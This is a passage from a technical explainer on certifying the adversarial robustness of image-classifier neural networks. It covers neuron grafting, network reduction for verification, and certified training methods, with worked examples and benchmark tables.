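On ConvHuge, the rerun certified only a third as many images as the published version. It also had 16 points more standard accuracy and about twice as many unstable neurons (9.2% against 4.4%), so it reflects a different trade-off and is not simply a failed reproduction. On ConvBig, the rerun's verified accuracy was about 4 points lower and its standard accuracy over 15 points higher, which many users would prefer. Grafting results evidently depend on training details as well as on the selection rule. Training details also affected the memory problem. In the rerun, the ungrafted ConvHuge had 17.3% unstable neurons and ran out of memory on fewer than ten images.

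The strongest evidence for the new selection rule comes from ConvHuge, where it more than tripled verified accuracy compared with the rerun and slightly improved standard and robust accuracy. It also matched the original 80% version's verified accuracy of 32.3%, with almost twice the standard accuracy. On ConvBig, verified accuracy rose by 11 points, but standard and robust accuracy each fell by about 3 points.

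### A loss on the slope of the upper line

The later variant also adds a training loss on the slope of each unstable neuron's upper line,

s = u/(u − l).

The slope s is close to 1 for a neuron that is nearly always active in the ball, close to 0 for one that is nearly always inactive, and 1/2 when the range extends equally far on both sides of zero. The loss is meant to push s away from 1/2. Because s depends only on the ratio of l to u, shrinking l and u by the same factor doesn't reduce this loss, though it can reduce the original ReLU-stability loss.

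The next comparison pairs the 2022 rule with the ReLU-stability loss and the later variant with the slope loss. Both also penalize large weights and prune small ones.

| Network | 2022 rule: standard | 2022 rule: robust | 2022 rule: verified | Later variant: standard | Later variant: robust | Later variant: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 57.7% | 49.0% | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
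| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 61.6% | 41.3% | 69.4% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 60.4% | 25.5% | 68.9% | 55.8% | 51.4% |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 89.0% | 74.5% | 60.0% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 99.3% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 86.7% | 81.8% |

ConvHuge now reaches 51.4% verified accuracy and 68.9% standard accuracy, compared with 32.3% and 40.8% for the 2022 version. Accuracy still fell on most of the other networks, and the higher verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes with lower robust accuracy.

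MNIST is the exception. The later variant's network was easier to verify, with only 0.25% of its neurons unstable, compared with 5.1% for the 2022 rule. But its verified accuracy was 13.5 points lower, because its robust accuracy, which is the upper limit on what any verifier can prove, was 11 points lower.

In a separate test on ConvBig, replacing the ReLU-stability loss with the slope loss raised verified accuracy from 41.3% to 45.4% under the 2022 rule for choosing neurons, but only from 49.7% to 50.6% under the new rule. The new rule contributed more to the improvement than the new loss did, but it also caused most of the drop in accuracy.

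It is less clear that the weighted-interval score itself is responsible. When the developers instead grafted the lowest-scoring neurons on CNN-B, verified accuracy fell only from 52.0% to 51.7%, a difference of three images, and standard accuracy rose from 71.1% to 71.9%. Both versions still drew on the most unstable neurons in each layer, so spreading the selection across layers may matter more than the order of the scores. The comparison covers one small network, and the score could matter more on ConvHuge.

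The advantage of the new rule also shrinks with other forms of adversarial training. In one case, ConvBig had higher verified accuracy with the new rule than with the 2022 rule (46.0% against 44.7%) but lower standard accuracy (70.4% against 73.9%). On CIFAR-100, however, the new rule improved both verified accuracy (25.5% against 22.2%) and standard accuracy (43.5% against 42.3%).

Sampling error can't explain the larger gains. The later version of CNN-B had a verified accuracy of 51.44% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, close to the 52.0% on the first 1,000.

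### A larger perturbation ball

At ε = 8/255, 37.4% of CNN-B's neurons were unstable before grafting, and the verifier certified 0.3% of the images. Grafting half of the neurons raised the share of certified images to only 4.7%. Grafting 80% raised it to 14.9%, but standard accuracy fell from 66.5% to 46.8%.

The later variant reached 15.7% verified accuracy and 52.9% standard accuracy without the slope loss, and 21.4% and 49.8% with it. Its developers compared these figures only with the 4.7%; the improvement over the 80% version is smaller. Still, the variant with the slope loss beat the 80% version on both verified and standard accuracy.

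With either method, even the best version was certified at this radius on fewer than half of the images it classified correctly.

### What the Lipschitz argument proves

The theory behind the later variant concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest L such that, for any two inputs in the ball, the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel. If the margin at the centre exceeds Lε, the margin stays positive throughout the ball. A smaller L can therefore make a certificate easier to obtain, provided the margin at the centre does not also shrink.

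One of the variant's lemmas claims that grafting a line with a slope of at most 1 never increases this constant. Its proof, however, uses a different quantity,

(U − L′)/(2ε),

where U and L′ are the upper and lower bounds computed for a neuron. This measures how wide the computed range is, not how steeply the function changes. For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the quotient is 1/2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the output rises as fast as the input when x is positive.

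A small counterexample shows that the claim fails for the true constant. The network

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Grafting 0.5x onto the second neuron gives ReLU(x) − x/2 = |x|/2, which has a constant of 1/2. The slope of the new line is well within the lemma's limit, yet the output now varies where it used to be fixed.

Interval arithmetic does not capture the change, because its bounds did not account for the cancellation that grafting removed. For x between −1 and 1, it bounds the original output between −1 and 1 and the grafted output between −0.5 and 1.5. Both ranges have width 2, so the quotient in the proof stays at 1.

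The argument also assumes that the grafted line is no higher than the ReLU's upper line at the upper end of the input range, and no lower than the ReLU's lower line at the lower end. Take a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 1. CROWN's rule gives it a lower line of slope 0, so its relaxed output lies between 0 and 1. The grafted function 0.5z has outputs from −1 to 0.5, which breaks the assumption at the lower end and increases the width from 1 to 1.5. Grafting removes the relaxation error at this neuron but passes a wider range to the next layer. With a lower line of slope 1, the relaxed output would run from −2 to 1 and the assumption would hold.

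A verifier needs no relaxation for a linear neuron, whatever its slope. This is why grafting can tighten a proof, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller Lipschitz constant or a tighter bound on every network.

The measurements are more encouraging than the lemma. The reported constant for CNN-B fell from 65.95 after adversarial training to 16.63 after grafting and training with the slope loss. The whole network was retrained, so the fall can't be credited to the linear functions alone. The constant is also only a rough guide to verified accuracy. Choosing neurons by their average score instead of their maximum score raised the constant by 42%, to 23.60, but lowered verified accuracy only from 52.0% to 50.2%.

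### Parametric ReLUs and other activation functions

Grafting makes a neuron entirely linear, while a parametric ReLU can be partway between an ordinary ReLU and a linear function. It outputs z for a positive input z and sz for a negative one, where the slope s is learned during training. With s = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU, and with s = 1 it is the identity function, the same as a graft with a = 1 and b = 0.

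For s between 0 and 1, the triangle around an unstable neuron has corners (l, sl), (0, 0) and (u, u), so

area = (1 − s)(−lu/2).

Raising s therefore shrinks the triangle in proportion, as long as l and u stay the same. In the two-neuron example, the upper line for each neuron becomes (1 + s)z/2 + 1 − s. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, linear bounds give

f ≥ 2.5 − 2(1 − s) − (1 + s)x₁ ≥ s − 0.5.

Any slope above 1/2 is therefore enough to certify the network without a split. Here the parametric ReLU makes the claim easier to prove without lowering the smallest margin, which stays at 0.5 for every s from 0 to 1.

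Unless s = 1, the neuron still has a bend at zero, so it remains unstable and branch and bound may still have to split it. A parametric ReLU can therefore improve the bounds without changing the unstable neuron ratio, which is another reason not to judge a method by that ratio alone. Like grafting, a larger s also removes some of the non-linearity the network needs to classify images.

Chen and colleagues did not test parametric ReLUs, but they tried grafting on a three-layer network with sigmoid activations, which are S-shaped curves with no exactly linear part. Grafting half of these neurons raised verified accuracy from 38.6% to 39.5%, a much smaller gain than on most of the ReLU networks. They attribute the smaller gain mainly to current verifiers' limited support for such functions. The later variant raised verified accuracy from 41.5% to 43.1% on a sigmoid version of CNN-B and from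 40.2% to 46.1% on a version with tanh, another S-shaped function. Standard accuracy fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points, respectively.

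## When a proof about a reduced network holds for the original

As the two-neuron example showed, a certificate for a pruned or grafted network does not by itself cover the original. It is enough if the reduced network is the one deployed, but anyone who wants to keep the original and its accuracy also needs a proof that the certificate holds for the original. One way to get this proof is to bound how far the two networks' outputs can differ. The other is to reduce the network using only steps that guarantee the certificate carries over.

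### Allowing for the difference

Let f be the original network and g the reduced one, and suppose that everywhere in the ball each class score of g is within τ of the same score of f. In the worst case, f gives the correct class y a score lower by τ than g does, and a rival k a score higher by τ. Therefore

f_y − f_k ≥ (g_y − τ) − (g_k + τ) = (g_y − g_k) − 2τ.

If a verifier proves that the margin of g stays above 2τ for every rival, the margin of f stays positive, so the certificate also covers f. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this and also proves that if the margin of g falls to −2τ or lower somewhere in the ball, f is not robust there. With τ = 0.3, a smallest margin of 0.7 for g guarantees a margin of at least 0.1 for f. A smallest margin of 0.5 for g would not show whether f is robust.

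The example has a single output, which is the margin, so the allowance is τ instead of 2τ. The original network is f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Pruning the second neuron raises the output by up to 2, and replacing its ReLU with 0.5z₂ (grafting) raises it by up to 1, so τ is 2 for the pruned network and 1 for the grafted one. The proven lower bound is 0.5 for both reduced networks, which is less than τ in each case, so neither bound transfers to the original.

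Subtracting τ leaves −1.5 for the pruned network and −0.5 for the grafted one. These are the same bounds that intervals and linear bounds gave for f directly, so pruning and grafting gained nothing. With a constant of 3.5, the grafted network's bound would be 1.5, which would transfer to f, but linear bounds can certify that version of f without grafting.

The direction of the error also matters. If we graft the neuron's upper line, z₂/2 + 1, instead of 0.5z, the new network never exceeds f, so any lower bound on it holds for f without an allowance for error. Its minimum is again −0.5, because this graft is the linear relaxation of that neuron written as a network.

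### Why τ is hard to bound

The bound τ has to hold for every input in the ball, and testing sample inputs gives only a lower bound on τ. Computing τ exactly requires searching the ball for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, and this verification problem still contains all the unstable neurons of f. In the extreme case where pruning leaves a network that always outputs 0, τ is the largest absolute score that f can produce in the ball.

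Li, Liu and colleagues give a formula that avoids the search. Write W′ for the pruned weights of a layer and ΔW for the change that pruning made to them. Let H be an upper bound on the absolute values entering the layer, and let ‖W‖ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. For a network with L layers,

τ ≤ the sum over all layers l of ‖ΔW_l‖ · H_{l−1} · ‖W′_{l+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W′_L‖.

Each term is the error that pruning introduces in one layer, multiplied by the largest factor by which later layers can amplify it. In the example, pruning deletes one output weight of size 1 from a neuron whose value is at most 2, so the formula gives τ ≤ 2, which is exact.

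Errors can grow quickly in deep networks. If every row sum is 4, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.64 after three more layers and to over 10,000 after ten. The formula also needs the bounds H for the original network, so the verifier still has to pass bounds through that network. ΔW includes every change to the weights, including changes from retraining. The pruning experiments described earlier mostly retrained the surviving weights, which can change all of them and make ΔW large even where pruning deleted little.

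Measurements on small networks suggest how serious the amplification is. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, replaced nearly stable ReLUs with straight lines in the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 hidden neurons each. When they allowed an error of up to 0.01 per neuron, they could replace only about two neurons per network, yet their bound on the output error was 525.1. The bound was 2.64 with a limit of 0.001, and 0.02 with a limit of 0.0001. They describe these bounds as far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller, but a transferred certificate must rely on the proven bound.

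Li, Liu and colleagues want small networks because their hardware, an Ising machine, can hold only a limited number of binary variables. The machine searches for the lowest value of a quadratic function of those variables. In their hybrid method, it proposes a pattern of active and inactive neurons, and an ordinary computer checks the pattern with linear programmes. If no input produces the pattern, the method looks for a few neurons whose states conflict and rules out every pattern that repeats the conflict. In a network with d inputs, such a conflict always exists among at most d + 1 neurons of one layer, given the states of the earlier layers.

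On a network with four inputs and 24 hidden neurons, this rule made the search 13.4 times as fast as the standard search, although the test used a conventional solver in place of the Ising machine. On an even smaller flower classifier, a real Ising machine took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, while a conventional mixed-integer solver took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds. The main experiments do not test the transfer condition, so it is unclear how often a pruned network's margin exceeds 2τ in practice.

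### Merging neurons in a safe direction

A reduction needs no τ if its error always has the same sign. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz prove claims of the form "the output never exceeds c". A lower bound on a margin fits this form if the network outputs the negative of the margin. They build a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's for every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

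Merging two neurons is safe only if both push the output in the same direction. The method therefore first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. Each copy keeps only positive or only negative outgoing weights, and raising its value either never lowers the output or never raises it. The split network computes the same function but can be four times as large. Two copies of the same kind in the same layer can then become one neuron:

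- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old ones if a higher value pushes the output up, and the smaller if it pushes the output down.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones.

For example, ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) merge into ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) if raising their values raises the network's output. Because x₁ and x₂ are outputs of earlier ReLUs and cannot be negative, the merged neuron's value is never lower than that of either original neuron.

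The merged network may be too inaccurate to prove the claim, so the method refines it step by step:

1. Verify the merged network. If the claim holds, it also holds for the original, and the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the verifier found and run the original network on it.
3. If the original also violates the claim, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
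4. If not, separate a neuron that contributed strongly to the false counterexample from its merged group, and return to step 1.

In the worst case the loop undoes every merger and ends with the original function. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network outputs −6 for one input. After two mergers the output is 6, and after a refinement it is 1. For this input, a claim that the output stays below 2 would be false of the merged network but true of the refined one.

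Merging the two neurons of our running example gives a poor bound. Their inputs can be negative, so we first replace each pixel by t = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. Then z₁ = t₁ + t₂ − 2 and z₂ = t₁ − t₂, and taking the larger of each pair of weights and constants gives ReLU(t₁ + t₂), with an outgoing weight twice as large. This neuron can reach 4, so the bound on f is 2.5 − 2 × 4 = −5.5, much worse than the −1.5 from intervals. The bound is worse because the original neurons' weights on the second pixel have opposite signs, and merging loses that difference. To avoid such pairs, one strategy from Elboher and colleagues first merges the neurons whose incoming weights differ least.

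Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks with the verifier Marabou. To their surprise, starting from the smallest possible network, with at most four neurons per hidden layer, usually worked best. In the runs that finished, Marabou reached an answer on a network with 268.8 neurons on average, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. They report that merging made Marabou significantly faster in most cases. But a 13% reduction is modest, and the verifier also has to spend time on every merged network that fails to give an answer.

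*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a safe form of neuron deletion to merging, and can restore a deleted neuron if the proof fails. In our example, deleting the second neuron raises the output, so a lower bound for the smaller network might not hold for f. The deletion is safe if we also subtract that neuron's largest value, 2, from the constant, because the new network, 0.5 − ReLU(z₁), never exceeds f. Its lower bound of −1.5 therefore holds for f, but is too low to certify anything.

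### Replacing neurons with constants

Neurons with almost constant outputs are better candidates for deletion. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) first bounds every neuron's output over the given input region. It then groups neurons in the same layer whose outputs stay close to a common value y, and replaces each group with one neuron that always outputs y. Finally, it adds an interval to the next layer to account for the possible error.

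Suppose two neurons output between 0.98 and 1.02 for every input in a region, and feed a later neuron with weights 2 and −1. Replacing both with the constant 1 changes the later neuron's input by at most (2 + 1) × 0.02 = 0.06, so the reduced network adds the interval from −0.06 to 0.06 to that input. The reduced network's outputs then include every output the original can produce in the region, so any property proved for all of them also holds for the original. The same neurons may vary more in another region, so each region generally needs its own reduced network.

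A checker can also separately confirm the link between the reduced network and the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the verifier produces one proof that the reduced network satisfies the claim and another that the reduced network's outputs contain those of the original. Without the second proof, a checker could confirm the claim only for the reduced network.

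### Removing stable neurons exactly

Stable neurons allow a reduction with no error because each one is linear throughout the ball. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, delete the inactive neurons and merge the active ones. If the next layer has n neurons, n merged neurons can carry the combined contribution of all the active neurons in the current layer.

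For example, a layer that feeds ten outputs might have 1,000 neurons, of which 200 are inactive, 700 active and 100 unstable. The reduction leaves the 100 unstable neurons and ten merged ones. The merged neurons pass through a ReLU, so they must never become negative. A merged neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ + 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1, can fall to −1, so the method adds 1 to its constant and subtracts the contribution of that 1 in the next layer. The method starts with the last hidden layer, which feeds only the few output neurons, and works backwards so that each layer feeds one that is already small.

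Determining exactly which neurons are stable is NP-hard, but the method does not need a complete list. It uses CROWN's linear bounds to identify stable neurons, and any that the bounds miss stay in the network. The table gives the average number of ReLUs before and after the reduction for six of the twelve networks.

| Network | Original | Reduced | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8 |
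| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 6,495 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 16,634 | 2,168 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, six layers of 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 1.5 |

Each reduction took between 0.1 and 3.5 seconds on average. Over all twelve networks, the reduced versions were 10.6 times smaller on average, and up to 95 times smaller on a single problem. But α,β-CROWN ran only 1.52 times as fast on average and, with a limit of 300 seconds, verified 11 more of about 360 problems. Even on the CIFAR-100 network, which had almost 40 times fewer neurons after reduction, it ran only 2.52 times as fast.

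This is probably because the reduction leaves all the unstable neurons in place. Each bound takes less time to compute, but the verifier still has the same neurons to split. Methods that apply more computationally demanding constraints to every neuron benefit more. PRIMA, which uses joint constraints on groups of neurons, ran about twice as fast and verified 60.6% more images on average, although it slowed down on some networks.

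In our example, both neurons are unstable on the whole square, so there is nothing to remove. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0), both are active, and the network reduces to 2.5 − 2x₁. A certificate for the reduced network on that ball also covers the original because the two networks agree at every point of the ball, even though they differ elsewhere.

### Removing active neurons from a semidefinite relaxation

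Boyer and colleagues also substitute linear formulas for active neurons, in their case to shrink a semidefinite relaxation. The linear bounds that they use for the resulting products between distant layers work as follows. Let p be a value from an earlier layer, between L and U, and let q ≥ 0 be the output of a later ReLU. Since p − L, U − p and q are all non-negative,

Lq ≤ pq ≤ Uq.

Every real behaviour of the network satisfies these inequalities, so a positive minimum still certifies the original network, as with any relaxation. (The paper prints the two bounds the wrong way round, with Uq as the lower one. This is presumably a slip, because constraints in that form would exclude real behaviours and the proof would no longer be sound.)

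Boyer and colleagues measured how much removing active neurons reduced computing time on an MNIST network with nine layers of 100 neurons. For one older method, it reduced the time by more than 50% at every ratio of active to unstable neurons. For an older layer-by-layer method, it reduced the time by more than 40% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one. For their own method, it reduced the time by more than 60% when the ratio was above 1.5, but they tested this on only ten images because the method is so slow when the active neurons are kept.

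The drawback is a lower minimum margin in the relaxed problem. The margin falls less when a larger share of neurons is stable, but on this small network the drop noticeably reduced the number of images their own method could certify. Zhong and colleagues avoid such a loss by keeping a few merged neurons in each layer, so no formula has to span several layers.

### Using a verifier to justify each removal

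A neuron can be unstable and still be unnecessary. Lahav and Katz use a verifier to look for three kinds of ReLU that a linear function can replace without changing the answer:

- The neuron is stable over the whole input region.
- The neuron is unstable, but later layers cancel the effect of replacing it, so the outputs stay the same.
- The replacement changes the scores but never the class with the highest score.

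For the last kind, they give the verifier two copies of the network, one with the ReLU and one with its replacement, and have it search for an input that the copies classify differently. If the region contains no such input, a robustness certificate for the smaller network also holds for the original on any ball inside that region. This is true even if the two networks' scores differ, because the certificate covers only the predicted class.

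Such queries can be harder than the original verification problem because they contain the network twice. To limit their number, Lahav and Katz first bound each neuron with mixed-integer programmes, stopping each programme after ten seconds. They then run the network on 100,000 random inputs to rule out neurons that clearly matter, and check the rest with Marabou, with a limit of four hours per query.

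Over the full input domain of the ACAS Xu networks, only 4.2% of the neurons were stable and therefore removable. Cutting the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts divides the domain into 32,768 boxes, and in a random sample of 50 of them, an average of 82.5% of the neurons were removable. Stable neurons accounted for 70.2 percentage points of this, and neurons that never affect the winning class accounted for the other 12.3. In some boxes the whole network reduced to a linear function, but in another only 58% of the neurons were removable.

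The computationally intensive equivalence proofs are worth doing only if many later proofs or computations use the same box. They also require a network with few inputs, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### Reusing the splits of an earlier proof

When a certificate does not hold for a changed network, the search that produced it can still save work. A branch-and-bound proof contains a list of cases that together cover the ball, whatever the network's weights are. After a small change to the weights, a verifier can start with the old cases and compute a new bound for each.

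Suppose we raise both output weights in the example by a tenth:

2.5 − 1.1ReLU(z₁) − 1.1ReLU(z₂).

The earlier proof ended with three cases: z₁ ≤ 0; z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0; and z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. Linear bounds for the new network give 0.3 in all three. The verifier therefore completes a proof for the new network with three bounds, instead of the five that the first search took. If one of the bounds had been negative, the verifier could have split that case further.

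The same approach could take the cases from a proof about a reduced network and try them on the original. This is sound because the verifier bounds the original in every case, but it helps only if both networks are hard to verify in the same places. The pruned and grafted versions of the example don't help, because a verifier can certify either one without splitting.

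## Networks trained to be easy to certify

Pruning and grafting alter a network that was hard to certify. Certified training intervenes earlier, optimizing the network at every training step to be easy to bound. The certificate then applies directly to the trained network, so it doesn't have to be transferred back to an original. Certified training lowers standard accuracy and usually takes longer than standard training.

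### Training on a bound

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is small when the correct class wins by a large margin. With two classes and margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Ideally, training a robust network would reduce the loss at the worst input in the perturbation ball, but finding that input is as hard as verification. Adversarial training therefore uses the worst input that an attack finds, which can underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training can overestimate it, because it computes the loss from a proven lower bound on the margin.

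In the two-neuron example f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 0.5. A perfect attack finds this minimum, which gives a loss of 0.47. The interval lower bound is −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.70, so interval training keeps changing this network even though it is already robust.

The easiest way to reduce the interval loss is often to switch neurons off. Suppose a neuron's input has a range with centre c and half-width w. After the ReLU, the width of the range is

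- 0 if the neuron is inactive,
- c + w if it is unstable,
- 2w if it is active.

Lowering c never widens the output range, and it narrows the range whenever the neuron is unstable. An active neuron is as stable as an inactive one but passes on its whole range, so the interval loss favours inactive neurons. In the example, subtracting 2 from z₁ raises the interval bound from −1.5 to 0.5, but the first neuron is then inactive over the whole square and contributes nothing to the classification.

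Training can also change the weights so that interval bounds are tighter. Much of their error arises when one pixel affects the output along paths with opposite signs, as x₂ does here. If both neurons computed x₁ alone, intervals would give the exact minimum, 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, but the output would no longer depend on x₂. Training a network to suit a crude bound limits the functions it can learn, which is one reason for its lower accuracy.

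*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared six certified training methods under common conditions and measured how stable the networks' neurons were. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with intervals alone for ε = 2/255, 0.97% of the neurons switched between active and inactive across 50 random perturbations, and interval bounds showed that at most 1.26% were unstable. In the adversarially trained networks that Chen and colleagues measured, which had different designs, about 11% to 31% of the neurons were unstable.

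An untrained network's interval bounds can be too wide at the full radius to guide training, so the methods start with a radius near zero and raise it over many epochs. Chen and colleagues cite early recipes that took 2,000 and 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the bounds from growing with depth, adding a penalty that controls which neurons are active, and applying batch normalisation before every ReLU. With these changes, Mao and colleagues needed 160 epochs at ε = 2/255 and 240 at 8/255.

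### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods use a loss that lies between the attack's loss and the interval bound's loss. SABR, from 2023, runs an attack and then applies intervals only to a small box around the input the attack finds. The box has radius λε, with λ below 1, and lies inside the original ball. In the example, the attack finds a point on the edge x₁ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the box covers x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and a range of width 0.2 for x₂. Intervals then give f ≥ 0.3 on the box, which is much closer than −1.5 to the true minimum of 0.5. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR also multiplies the bounds at each ReLU by 0.8, which further loosens the requirements on the network.

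MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the two losses together:

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.

With α = 0.02, the example's loss is 0.50, barely above the attack's 0.47. Such small weights are realistic. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at ε = 2/255, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at ε = 8/255.

Neither loss is a sound bound, because the attack may miss the worst input and the small box covers only part of the ball. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the whole ball after training.

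The large difference in α fits another measurement by Mao and colleagues. They divided the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds, using a linear approximation of the network around each input. A ratio near 1 means the intervals are almost exact. At small radii, the networks with the highest verified accuracy had the lowest ratios, close to 0. Training had left them flexible, and verifying them required branch and bound. At large radii, the ratios were much higher and no longer predicted which network would do best. Relaxing the interval loss too far at those radii can reduce verified accuracy.

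The number of inactive neurons was a poor predictor of accuracy. On MNIST, MTL-IBP had higher standard and verified accuracy than pure interval training at both radii, with fewer active neurons at ε = 0.1 and more at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

### Why a tighter relaxation can train a worse network

Training with linear bounds often produces worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though linear bounds prove more about most finished networks. This is known as the paradox of certified training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes interval bounds as the core of all recent leading methods.

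The explanations concern how the bound changes as training changes the weights. Mao and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2021), who blamed a non-smooth loss, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who blamed discontinuity and sensitivity.

CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line can make a bound discontinuous. Take a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to u. While u is below 1, the lower line has slope 0, and the neuron's output has the lower bound 0. When u reaches 1, the slope jumps to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Training follows gradients, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. The interval lower bound stays at 0 throughout.

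Linear bounds can also change in complicated ways when the weights change slightly. The slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), is a quotient whose terms depend on all the earlier weights, and calculating the bounds for a deep network involves multiplying many such quotients. Interval bounds need only sums, products and maxima.

Balauca and colleagues (2024) proposed smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise, which should help if irregularity is the problem. However, Mao and colleagues report that interval bounds remain the most effective choice for training.

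Results for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, suggest that the paradox depends on the radius and on tuning. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final margin. In the CTBench experiments on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher than that of pure interval training at ε = 2/255 and 2.7 points lower at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues then tuned it more thoroughly and widened its lead at 2/255 to about 5 points. They also let the method shift from linear bounds towards intervals during training. At 2/255 the best settings kept some of the linear bounds to the end, while at 8/255 training had to finish on almost pure intervals.

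SABR and MTL-IBP estimate the worst-case loss more closely than intervals do, and at small radii they train clearly better networks. This also counts against a simple rule that precision harms training. Both methods gain their precision by giving up soundness during training, and they still compute the loss using only intervals and attacks.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

The next table compares results from CTBench, by Mao and colleagues, with those of Kaulen and colleagues. Both teams used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with over 10 million parameters, and allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds per image. Mao's team used the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, and Kaulen's team used α,β-CROWN. Each cell gives verified accuracy followed by standard accuracy.

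| Training | 2/255, Mao and colleagues | 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255, Mao and colleagues | 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 55.99% / 67.49% | 55.99% / 69.18% | 35.28% / 48.51% | 35.35% / 50.98% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% / 67.60% | 60.94% / 76.33% | 32.59% / 48.25% | 33.77% / 55.11% |
| SABR | 63.61% / 77.86% | 64.44% / 80.15% | 35.34% / 52.71% | 34.96% / 54.93% |
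| MTL-IBP | 64.41% / 78.82% | 64.54% / 79.87% | 35.41% / 54.28% | 35.27% / 54.18% |

At ε = 2/255, the best networks combine about 64.5% verified accuracy with 80% standard accuracy, close to the 64.4% and 81.55% that De Palma reached with an adversarially trained teacher.

The proofs also leave little uncertainty about how robust these networks are. For a network trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 64.41% of the images, and their attacks failed on 67.69%. An adversarially trained CNN7 had 72.41% robust accuracy, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images.

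At a perturbation size of 8/255, an adversarially trained CNN7 had 35.93% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy can be only slightly higher than the 35.41% proven for MTL-IBP. However, it classified 78.71% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 54.28% for MTL-IBP. A stronger form of adversarial training reached 42.48% accuracy under attack, but nobody knows how much of that would hold against every perturbation of this size.

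Ordinary training gave 91.27% standard accuracy. MTL-IBP's standard accuracy was about 12 points lower at ε = 2/255 and 37 points lower at 8/255. The loss can be very small on an easier task. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network with the best verified accuracy in CTBench (98.52%) had 99.16% standard accuracy, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training.

Progress at the larger radius has nearly stopped. The 2021 version of interval training already certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, less than half a percentage point below the best figure in the table. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance there has stalled and that earlier comparisons exaggerated the advantage of newer methods because the older ones were poorly tuned.

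The methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that 452 of 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of six networks. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some images may therefore be intrinsically hard for this kind of training, whichever loss it uses.

All the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because both teams chose settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search for CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the trade-offs between standard and verified accuracy were always worse.

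Searching for good settings can take far more computation than training the chosen network. Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials each, then spent 1,311 hours verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for ε = 2/255 and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR networks. Cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which trade-offs were best. They recommend designing future methods for quick verification instead of relying on longer time limits.

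### What grafting saves in comparison

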